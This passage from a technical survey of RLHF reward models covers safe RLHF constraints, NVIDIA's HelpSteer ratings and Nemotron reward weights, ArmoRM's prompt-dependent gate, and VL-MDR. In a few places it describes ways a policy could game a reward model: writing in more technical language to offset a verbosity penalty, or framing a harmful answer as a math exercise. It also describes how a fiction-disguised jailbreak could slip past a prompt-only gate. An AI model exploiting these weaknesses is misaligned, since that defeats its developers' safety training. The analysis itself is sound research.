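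However, HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the two loss terms that use the safety labels. This loss does not set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses at zero. Even if the guarantee holds for a limit of 0, it may therefore not show that the average response is safe.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

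maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ·max(E[C(x, y)] − b, 0)

This method is similar to RePO, but it averages the costs before removing the negative values, so costs of +3 and −3 average to 0 and incur no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't enforce safety for each response and argue that doing so would make training brittle.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit. For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and the developer will accept an average cost up to 0.1 above the limit. A penalty of λ = 100 is enough, because exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 would subtract more than 10 points, and no increase in reward could make up for that. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy. In practice, they used a moderate λ chosen by experiment, so the proof does not guarantee that the policy they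 trained stays close to the limit.

Human judges compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found it more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455, and more helpful in 602 and less helpful in 503. The researchers also tested both policies on 120 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction. The new method's own cost model classified 106 of the new policy's responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons don't show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

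### Setting the limit after training

Changing the limit in any of these methods normally requires retraining the policy. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2026, leaves the policy unchanged. The developer generates several responses to a small set of prompts and uses their rewards and costs to estimate the λ that just meets the limit. The search for λ is simple because the expected cost never rises as λ increases. Best-of-n sampling then selects the response with the highest R − λC.

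LARA also limits only the average cost. Its theory applies to methods that choose between complete responses, and the estimated λ is only a heuristic for methods that steer each word as the model writes. The proof that the estimate will be close to the correct value assumes bounded rewards and costs and a single, clearly defined best λ. The calibration prompts must also resemble the prompts that users will send.

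In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the estimated λ was 0.6. Lower values pushed the cost over the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Best-of-n with this weight balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that didn't retrain the policy, but Safe RLHF did better overall.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, though, changing λ made little difference to either helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models used as judges. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities well. Changing λ may also affect the scores from this family of reward and cost models more than it affects the answers' actual quality. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations.

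In 2026, some of the same researchers proposed constraining the whole distribution of costs, because a limit on the average can miss rare but severe failures.

### When the cost model is wrong

All of these methods depend on the cost model's accuracy. If it gives a harmful answer a cost of −1, RePO applies no penalty, and the answer helps the policy meet any limit on average cost. HC-RLHF's final test wouldn't detect the error either, because it uses the same cost model. If the cost model instead scores harmless chemistry answers too highly, the average cost rises, and the Lagrangian method makes the policy more cautious on every topic.

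Pandit and colleagues found evidence that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words more than to meaning. The model flagged two responses as unsafe: one that advised someone without a lockpick to call a locksmith, and a refusal that described social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". In a larger test, human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF were safe, but the cost model recognised only 86 safe responses.

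The size of this gap calls for some caution. Peng and colleagues found that a publicly released Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF model's responses safe, while the figure in Pandit and colleagues' test was 9.4%. The prompts were different, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy, because human reviewers judged most of the responses in the second test safe.

Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Bradley-Terry comparisons. They argue that ranking safe responses against each other can push some of their scores above zero, because five responses have five safety labels but produce ten comparisons. This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes two label terms for every comparison. The labels therefore keep the same weight relative to the comparisons as the number of responses grows.

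Their alternative is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. It classified 786 of the same 1,000 responses as safe. Human reviewers agreed on 714 of these and judged the other 72 unsafe. Dai and colleagues had also tried a plain safety classifier as the source of costs, and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined loss did. The two results may differ because Pandit and colleagues deliberately included harmless answers with alarming words and harmful answers to disguised requests in their training data.

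## HelpSteer and Nemotron: five attributes rated by people

Llama 2 and Safe RLHF separate helpfulness from safety but treat helpfulness as a single quality. NVIDIA, which develops the Nemotron language models, split it further. Annotators for its HelpSteer datasets rated every response on five attributes, and NVIDIA trained reward models to predict all five ratings.

### Five ratings for each response

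The first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), has over 37,000 responses, each rated by one annotator. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used fewer responses in *HelpSteer2* but checked the ratings much more carefully. HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. The researchers removed non-English prompts and those containing code because they did not expect their roughly 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, to be able to judge them. Most of the responses came from several generations of NVIDIA's models, and the two responses to a prompt always came from different sources.

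Annotators gave each response a rating from 0 to 4 on these attributes:

- Helpfulness: how well the response does what the user wanted.
- Correctness: whether the facts are right and nothing necessary is missing.
- Coherence: whether the response is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- Complexity: how sophisticated the language is, from words a child would understand (0) to the language of an expert (4).
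- Verbosity: how long and detailed the response is for what the prompt asks, from as short as possible (0) to wordy (4).

A higher rating is better for the first three attributes, but not necessarily for complexity and verbosity. The attributes also overlap. The guidelines, printed in full in the first version of *HelpSteer2*, describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so that rating should already reflect whether an answer is correct and clear.

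In one example from the guidelines, the prompt is a paragraph about a pop song, followed by a yes-or-no question about whether it contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" is just as correct and coherent, but it gets 3 for helpfulness, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

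### How far the annotators agreed

At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with everyone else, and reviewers checked every annotation at least twice. Finally, they dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. The final dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

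Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that squares the gap between ratings, so a gap of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Average rating | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.87 | 1 |
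| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 3.64 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 2.00 | 0.06 |

The final figures probably overstate how well people agree on these attributes, because removing ratings that disagree raises agreement. *Poolwise* (2026) re-analysed HelpSteer2 by comparing single annotators with the others, and found a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for coherence and 0.31 for complexity. This measure differs from kappa but shows the same gap between the first two attributes and the others.

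Coherence may have a low kappa partly because its ratings vary so little. The average rating was 3.64 out of 4, so annotators were mostly choosing between 3 and 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are alike.

Complexity has a different problem, which is that it depends mostly on the prompt. *Poolwise* reports a correlation of 0.65 between the complexity ratings of two responses to the same prompt, but −0.08 between their helpfulness ratings. A question about tax law, for example, will get technical answers from almost any model. Reward models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the complexity those responses share doesn't help tell them apart.

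### The halo effect

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer, so correctness alone accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose because newer models nearly always write coherently, which leaves mistakes as the main reason an answer is unhelpful. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. They welcome this drop because a reward model trained on such ratings is less likely to learn that long answers are good.

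The high correlation may also come from the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the ratings of individual attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike in 1920. An annotator who likes an answer may give it a high rating for correctness without checking the facts. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that this is a particular risk with language models, because people tend to mistake fluent writing for true statements.

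In HelpSteer2, the same person gave all five ratings, so one impression could have affected all of them. The agreement figures offer slight evidence of this. When the researchers dropped samples with large disagreements about helpfulness, agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.79 for helpfulness and from 0.72 to 0.79 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. So annotators who disagreed about helpfulness usually disagreed about correctness too.

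A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a factual error that one annotator noticed and another missed, because noticing it would lower both ratings. Wrong answers are also less helpful. The correlation of 0.94 therefore doesn't show that the annotators judged badly. Having different people rate different attributes would be a better test. The low correlation for verbosity doesn't settle the question either, because neither end of the verbosity scale is better, so a favourable impression wouldn't clearly raise or lower the rating.

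More recent evidence suggests that people's ratings of an attribute also reflect other features of the response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and responses with lists and headings as more helpful. The associations were weak, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.07, and some may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more facts.

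Using a language model as the annotator may make the overlap worse. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on four attributes in a single output. GPT-4's ratings for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human ratings. A language model predicts each new word from the text so far, so the first rating it writes can influence the next. GPT-4 is an old model, but its ratings were used in UltraFeedback and other widely used datasets.

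### Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and its weights

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* consists of a 340-billion-parameter base model and a single linear layer. The layer converts the feature vector at the end of the response into five scores, one for each attribute, typically between 0 and 4. NVIDIA trained the model on HelpSteer2 by minimising the squared error between its scores and the human ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues also trained a smaller version the same way from Llama 3 70B.

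For users who want a single number, NVIDIA published a weight for each score:

| Attribute | 340B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | −0.40 |

Suppose the 340B model predicts exactly the ratings that the guidelines give for the two answers about religious comments. Its weights then give these totals:

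"No": 0.3×4 + 0.74×4 + 0.46×4 + 0.47×0 − 0.33×0 = 6.00

Full sentence: 0.3×3 + 0.74×4 + 0.46×4 + 0.47×1 − 0.33×2 = 5.51

The 70B model's weights give the same ranking with a wider gap:

"No": 0.65×4 + 0.8×4 + 0.45×4 + 0.55×0 − 0.4×0 = 7.60

Full sentence: 0.65×3 + 0.8×4 + 0.45×4 + 0.55×1 − 0.4×2 = 6.70

The concise answer scores higher both times, but a longer answer can score higher if it is also more complex, because both sets of weights add more for a point of complexity than they subtract for a point of verbosity. Another example in the guidelines, a list of about 20 ways to prevent or treat eczema, has ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. It scores 5.52 with the 340B weights and 6.75 with the 70B weights. A short answer in plain words with the same helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 0 for complexity and verbosity, would score 4.96 and 6.15. A policy could therefore offset the verbosity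 penalty by writing in more technical language.

Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights by searching in steps of 0.01 for the combination that scored best on RewardBench, the benchmark they then used to report their results, so the weights don't measure what people care about either. For the 340B model, searching in steps of 0.1 instead lowered the score by 0.1 points, using only whole numbers lowered it by 0.2, and using the helpfulness score alone lowered it by 1.0. The other four scores therefore added at most 1 point, and some of that may come from fitting the weights to the test. The 340B model's weight for correctness is more than twice its weight for helpfulness, but this doesn't mean correctness is more than twice as important, because the human ratings for the two are so similar that moving weight from one to the other would probably change few rankings.

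### Better ratings or more attributes?

The 340B model scored 92.0 on RewardBench in June 2024, the highest score at the time. It did especially well on the hard chat questions, beating the next-best model by 6.5 points. The 70B model scored 88.8.

The first version of *HelpSteer2* gives the five attributes part of the credit. It argues that a reward model trained on preference pairs may confuse length with quality, because longer answers are often more helpful, while a model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to tell them apart. A later section covers how well the scores separate length from quality in practice.

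However, a comparison in the same work suggests that the improvement came from the data instead. The researchers trained the same Llama 3 70B model on the original HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes, and it scored only 66.1. The 22.7-point improvement must therefore come from changes other than the attributes, such as more varied responses and more careful ratings. The same model scored 73.9 when trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so HelpSteer's single-annotator attribute ratings were less useful than ordinary preference data in this test.

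When Wang, Dong and colleagues trained policies with DPO and PPO, they left complexity and verbosity out of the reward. They used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, which they found best at telling chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. Even without a verbosity penalty, responses didn't get longer with PPO. They averaged 1,514 characters before training and 1,497 after. But PPO ran for only 64 steps, so this is weak evidence that the reward keeps responses from getting longer.

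Correctness had the largest weight in that reward, but the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56 after PPO. The researchers suspect the score fell because few training prompts were multiple-choice questions like those in the test. NVIDIA also used the attribute scores for SteerLM, a method that trains a policy to produce responses with requested ratings.

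### Ratings against preferences on the same data

Because the 340B model's weights are fixed, the five attributes can improve its rankings only through the effect of the extra ratings on training. To test whether they do, researchers need to train one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, with the same prompts and responses.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, though their main question was whether to train on ratings or preferences. Earlier studies couldn't compare the two fairly because the labels came from different datasets. NVIDIA had the HelpSteer2 annotators rate two responses, then say which was better, whether it was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and why. Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. The researchers averaged the three most similar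 answers for each pair. Dropping pairs with wide disagreement or no clear overall preference left 7,118.

The strength of preference closely matched the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. The preferences also added new information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

The researchers tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. One was the standard version, and another was Llama 2's version with a margin. They also introduced a scaled version:

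loss = −m·log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the chosen response leads by 1, the standard loss is 0.31 and the scaled loss for a "much better" pair is 0.94, which is like showing the model that pair three times. Llama 2's version, with m = 3, would give a loss of 2.13, because a lead of 1 is 2 points short of the required margin.

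All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with Llama 2's margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

A model trained on helpfulness alone beat one trained on all five attributes by 0.6 points. The five-attribute model did better on hard chat questions (85.5 against 84.2) but worse on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning. In the earlier experiment, using only the 340B model's helpfulness score lowered the result by 1.0 point, but that model had been trained on all five attributes. Training a separate model on helpfulness alone is a better test of whether the extra ratings help, and on this evidence they don't improve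 the ranking of answers.

A gap of 0.6 points is small and could change with another dataset or training run. The comparison also favours the helpfulness rating, because RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better response overall, and HelpSteer2's annotators were told to treat helpfulness as overall quality. The other ratings might help more on a benchmark that tested which response had fewer factual errors, though probably only modestly, since correctness and helpfulness are correlated.

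Ratings and preferences worked about equally well once the preference loss was scaled by the strength of each preference, but combining them worked better. The researchers first trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss, which raised its score to 93.7. They reached 94.1 with ExPO, which moves the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them. They tried extrapolation factors in steps as small as 0.01 and chose 1.52.

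NVIDIA's model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on October 1, 2024, but the next-best model scored 93.8. On hard chat questions, NVIDIA's model scored 85.7 and the runner-up scored 91.4. Most of that gap came from questions for which GPT-4 had chosen the right answer, where NVIDIA's model was 11 to 19 points behind. It was within about 2 points on questions for which humans had chosen the answer. The researchers suspect that the runner-up had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data. A difference of a few tenths of a point on RewardBench is not a good reason to prefer one training method over another.

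The written reasons for the preferences were less useful for training than the preferences themselves. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. This result comes from fewer than 7,000 examples and may not hold with more data.

### What NVIDIA gave up with the five scores

The model that scored 94.1 outputs one number. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues prefer a single score because it avoids conflicts between the five objectives during training and means nobody has to choose weights to combine them. They acknowledge that the attribute scores give more information about a response, such as whether it is wordy but simple.

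Their model also lost the fixed scale that training on ratings provides. Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. The model's scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. *Poolwise* attributes 57% of the variation in its scores to differences between prompts, compared with 2% for the human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

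This matters to a developer who wants to keep every training example above a certain quality, but not for best-of-n. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering data and Bradley-Terry models for reinforcement learning. A model that predicts only helpfulness would also have a fixed scale, so this is an argument for using ratings but not for rating five attributes.

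The new reward model was effective for training policies. Training against it with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 55.7 to 85.0. The average response also grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The trained policy also did well on a benchmark that corrects for length, which suggests that the extra text was useful. However, language models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and they may share the reward model's biases.

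### Later data and models

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), provides human preferences across a range of tasks and languages, whereas HelpSteer2 had excluded code and languages other than English.

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA replaced the linear layer with a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model reads two responses to the same prompt, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score, and adds a score that ranks the two (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Helpfulness is the only one of the five HelpSteer attributes that still has its own score. The model can mention an error or needless length in its reasoning, but it doesn't score these separately, so a developer can't weight them.

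NVIDIA says it made the change because such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, and it cites other researchers' work to support this. Its own results show the reward model becoming more accurate on benchmarks as training continues, which isn't a direct test of reward hacking.

A year earlier, NVIDIA's reward models that wrote justifications had performed poorly. NVIDIA had trained those models to imitate reasons that annotators had written. It built the newer one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that could already reason at length, and trained it with reinforcement learning. Either the starting model or the training method could explain the improvement.

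## ArmoRM: attribute weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) has 19 attribute heads and a gating network that sets their weights separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Wisconsin–Madison released it in 2024. NVIDIA's published weights, by contrast, are the same for every prompt, so a point of verbosity lowers the overall score by the same amount whether the user wants a thorough explanation or a quick answer.

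### Nineteen linear regressions

Wang and colleagues took their backbone from an existing reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They froze it, so its parameters no longer changed, and added new linear heads to predict ratings from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Rated examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
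| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One overall score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a language model acting as judge |
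| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

The researchers rescaled all ratings from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as the two kinds of helpfulness, because the raters and their instructions differed. About 200 people rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

No response has all 19 ratings, so the training loss skips the missing ones. Because the backbone is frozen, the heads share no trainable parameters, and fitting them amounts to 19 separate linear regressions. Ratings for code style therefore can't improve the correctness head. The extra labels can improve the heads' weights, but the features remain those of the original Bradley-Terry model. The method also takes very little compute. Wang and colleagues saved the feature vectors once and fitted the heads on a CPU.

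Every head scores every response, including kinds that were not in its training data. The safety head was trained only on BeaverTails' red-teaming prompts, and four of the five code heads measure qualities that only the code dataset covers. It is unclear what a head's score means for other kinds of response, such as a "code readability" score for a poem.

### Subtracting verbosity

Most of the heads gave higher scores to wordier responses. NVIDIA's weighted sum offsets this kind of bias with a negative weight on verbosity. ArmoRM's gate can't do so, because its weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Wang and colleagues instead correct each score before applying the weights:

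corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected score has zero correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. The correlation is Spearman's, which compares rankings. With Pearson correlation, λ would equal the correlation between the attribute and verbosity scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the attribute score and divided by that of the verbosity score.

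Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.6 and equal standard deviations, so λ is 0.6. A wordy answer that scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.80 for verbosity gets a corrected score of 0.70 − 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.22. A concise answer that scores 0.65 and 0.40 gets 0.65 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.41, so it now ranks higher.

This correction removes the average relationship between an attribute and verbosity on UltraFeedback, and that relationship may differ on other kinds of prompts. It deducts just as much when the user needs a detailed answer, so it can remove some of the credit for quality along with the bias. It also relies on the verbosity head, which was trained on only 35,000 responses. If that head fails to detect some kind of padding, the correction won't penalise it.

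### How the gate sets the weights

The gate's input is the backbone's feature vector at the end of the prompt. The backbone processes text from left to right, so this vector doesn't depend on the response, and the backbone already computes it when scoring the response. The gate passes the vector through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and outputs 19 weights.

Consider a simplified version with three attributes, in which two responses to the same prompt have these scores:

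| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Total with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe answer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The first set of weights suits a dangerous request and ranks the refusal first. The second, which might suit a mathematics question, reverses the order. If helpfulness and correctness have equal weights, the refusal wins whenever safety has more than a third of the total weight.

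The gate learns the attribute weights from about a million preference pairs in ten datasets, without labels for each prompt's correct weights, while the backbone and the heads stay frozen. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss but multiplies the difference between the two total scores by a factor β.

The scaling factor β is necessary because ArmoRM's scores lie close together. Without it, a score difference of 0.02 would give the higher-scoring response only a 50.5% probability of being preferred. With β at its starting value of 100, that probability is 88%. If people preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer, raising the weight on safety for that prompt reduces the loss. After training on many such pairs, prompts with similar feature vectors get similar weights.

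Training favors any weights that rank the pairs correctly, even if the attributes' names have little to do with the prompt. In a blog post about the model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues list the three weights largest in magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". They are 0.20 for code complexity, −0.11 for verbosity (negative because of the correction) and 0.08 for UltraFeedback's instruction following. The other 16 attributes share up to 0.72 of the weight, and none has more than 0.08.

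The attribute scores in this example make more sense than the weights. On HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, the model predicts 2.8 for helpfulness (the human rating was 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). But a developer who used the weights to explain the total score would conclude that code complexity mattered most in a question about vocabulary. A single example can't show how common this is. A later section covers causal tests of what ArmoRM's scores respond to.

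### What a prompt-only gate misses

ArmoRM's gate effectively gives each prompt its own linear head. For any one prompt, the total is still a fixed weighted sum, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a very low score on another.

The weights also don't depend on the response. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and one answer recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. The prompt looks harmless, so the gate might assign weights of 0.4 to helpfulness, 0.5 to correctness and 0.1 to safety. If the heads give the dangerous answer 4, 3 and 0 on these attributes, its total is 3.1. A safe but less thorough answer with scores of 2, 2 and 4 gets 2.2. Llama 2's threshold rule would catch the dangerous answer on any prompt, provided the safety model gave it a low enough score.

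A gate that also read the response could raise the weight on safety when the response mentioned bleach and ammonia. But the policy could then influence the weights, for example by learning to present a harmful answer as a mathematics exercise so that safety counted for less. ArmoRM mostly avoids this problem because the policy doesn't write the prompt. The protection is weaker in longer conversations, where the prompt includes the policy's own earlier answers.

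Misreading a dangerous prompt is the more serious error. If a user disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as fiction and the gate treats it as creative writing, the weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 rank the unsafe answer first, by 3.1 to 1.8. This happens even if the safety head correctly gives that answer a 0, because safety has a weight of only 0.1.

The opposite mistake does less damage. Suppose the gate treats a programmer's question about how to kill a process as dangerous and assigns weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A helpful answer with scores of 4, 3 and 4 gets 3.9, and a refusal with scores of 1, 2 and 4 gets 3.5. The helpful answer still wins, but its lead falls from 1.7 to 0.4. This assumes that the safety head scores the answer as safe. The head and the gate use the same backbone, so if the backbone's features react to the word "kill", both may make the same mistake.

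A gate that takes only the prompt as input also can't adapt to different users. A chemistry teacher and a ten-year-old who type the same question get the same weights, unless they say something about themselves in the conversation.

### The RewardBench results of 2024

ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it came out in May 2024. Wang and colleagues later compared it with several other models, including the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward:

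| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (8B) | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Bradley-Terry model that supplied the backbone (8B) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Pairwise preference model (8B) | 85.7 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 74.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 |

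ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of an NVIDIA model more than 40 times its size. The scores compared here include older test sets at half weight. NVIDIA reports 92.0 for its model without those sets, and ArmoRM would score 90.8 without them, a gap of 1.2 points.

The gain of 5.4 points over the Bradley-Terry model came almost entirely from hard chat and reasoning. ArmoRM did slightly worse on ordinary chat and the older test sets. Because the backbone was frozen, the comparison shows that the Bradley-Terry model's features contained enough information to score 89.0, although its original head scored only 83.6 with them.

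It is much harder to tell which part of ArmoRM accounts for its accuracy. The attribute ratings, the verbosity correction, the gate and the preference pairs used to train the gate were all new. Wang and colleagues report no results for a version with fixed weights or for one without the verbosity correction. Another useful test would be to train a single linear head on the same frozen features with the same million pairs. If it also scored about 89, the attributes and the gate would have added nothing to accuracy.

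The pairwise preference model takes two responses as input and picks the better one. It uses no attribute scores or gate, yet it scored 94.7 for reasoning, so most of ArmoRM's gain in that category may have come from something else, such as better training data. ArmoRM's data included 50,000 rated code examples and 80,000 preference pairs from a dataset of worked mathematics problems.

ArmoRM's advantage on hard chat looks more distinctive, since it beat both other 8B models by about 11 points. The verbosity correction could explain this if the wrong answers in that category tend to be wordy and polished. But NVIDIA's 70B model scored 80.3 on hard chat with fixed weights, so a gate isn't necessary for a good result.

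### Testing the gate separately

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, ran the missing comparison for a different kind of reward model. Their model, VL-MDR, scores answers to questions about images on 21 attributes, such as object counting, geometry and harmful content. It uses the image and question to pick the three attributes that seem most relevant, then weights their scores. The other 18 attributes get a weight of zero.

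Suppose the question is how many dogs are to the left of a fence, and the model picks object location, object counting and comparison between objects. If its importance values for them are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An answer with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 gets a weighted total of 0.77.

To train VL-MDR, Chen and colleagues had three large vision-language models choose the relevant attributes and judge which of two answers was better on each. They kept about 321,000 pairs on which the models agreed. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they also trained the language part of the backbone, so the attribute labels could improve the features.

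They tested several versions, all trained on the same 200,000 examples. The scores are for VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs involving images:

| Version | Attribute preferences used in training | Gate | Overall accuracy | Average across categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | No | No | 64.6 | 60.9 |
| 7 attributes | Yes | Yes | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| 21 attributes | No | Yes | 68.7 | 65.9 |
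| 21 attributes | Yes | No | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| 21 attributes | Yes | Yes | 70.8 | 70.0 |

With 21 labeled attributes and no gate, accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with a single score. Adding the gate raised it by another 1.0 point, a difference small enough that another training run could change it. Most of the improvement in this experiment therefore came from the extra heads and their labels rather than from varying the weights by prompt.

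One reason may be that the attributes usually agree. When every relevant attribute favours the same response, any non-negative weights on them give the same ranking. Before filtering, all three attribute judgements matched the overall preference in 64.3% of Chen and colleagues' pairs, so the choice of weights could matter in only about a third of the pairs.

Accuracy was highest when the gate picked three attributes and fell when it picked more. Chen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant attributes add noise. But each of their training examples has exactly three labeled attributes, which may be why three works best.

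When most attributes get zero weight, choosing the wrong attributes for a prompt does more harm. If the gate selects none of the three safety attributes, an answer's safety scores have no effect. The full model scored only 51.2% on the safety questions in Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing yields about 50%, while two reward models with a single score reached 89.9% and 92.9%. The gate may have left out the safety attributes on these questions, or the safety heads may have scored the answers inaccurately. On another benchmark's safety questions, VL-MDR scored 81.3%, higher than any other open reward model in the comparison, so the weakness isn't general.

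The gate adds little computation. VL-MDR adds about 18 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter backbone, or 0.25%, and took 0.218 GPU-hours to score VL-RewardBench, compared with 0.216 for Skywork-VL, a scalar model, and 0.518 for a reward model that writes out its reasoning. But when Chen and colleagues used the reward models to choose DPO training pairs for the same policy, VL-MDR's pairs gave nearly the same results as Skywork-VL's. The resulting policies tied on two of four tests, and the one trained on VL-MDR's pairs scored 0.1 and 0.3 points higher on the other two.

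VL-MDR averages 71.8% across VL-RewardBench categories when trained on all its data. Other recent models score much higher. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports 82.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model whose main innovation is scoring several responses in one pass. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a "classical reward model" that beat the previous best overall accuracy by 14.2%. Neither result isolates the effect of attributes, because the backbones and training data also differ.

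### A gate for Turkish law

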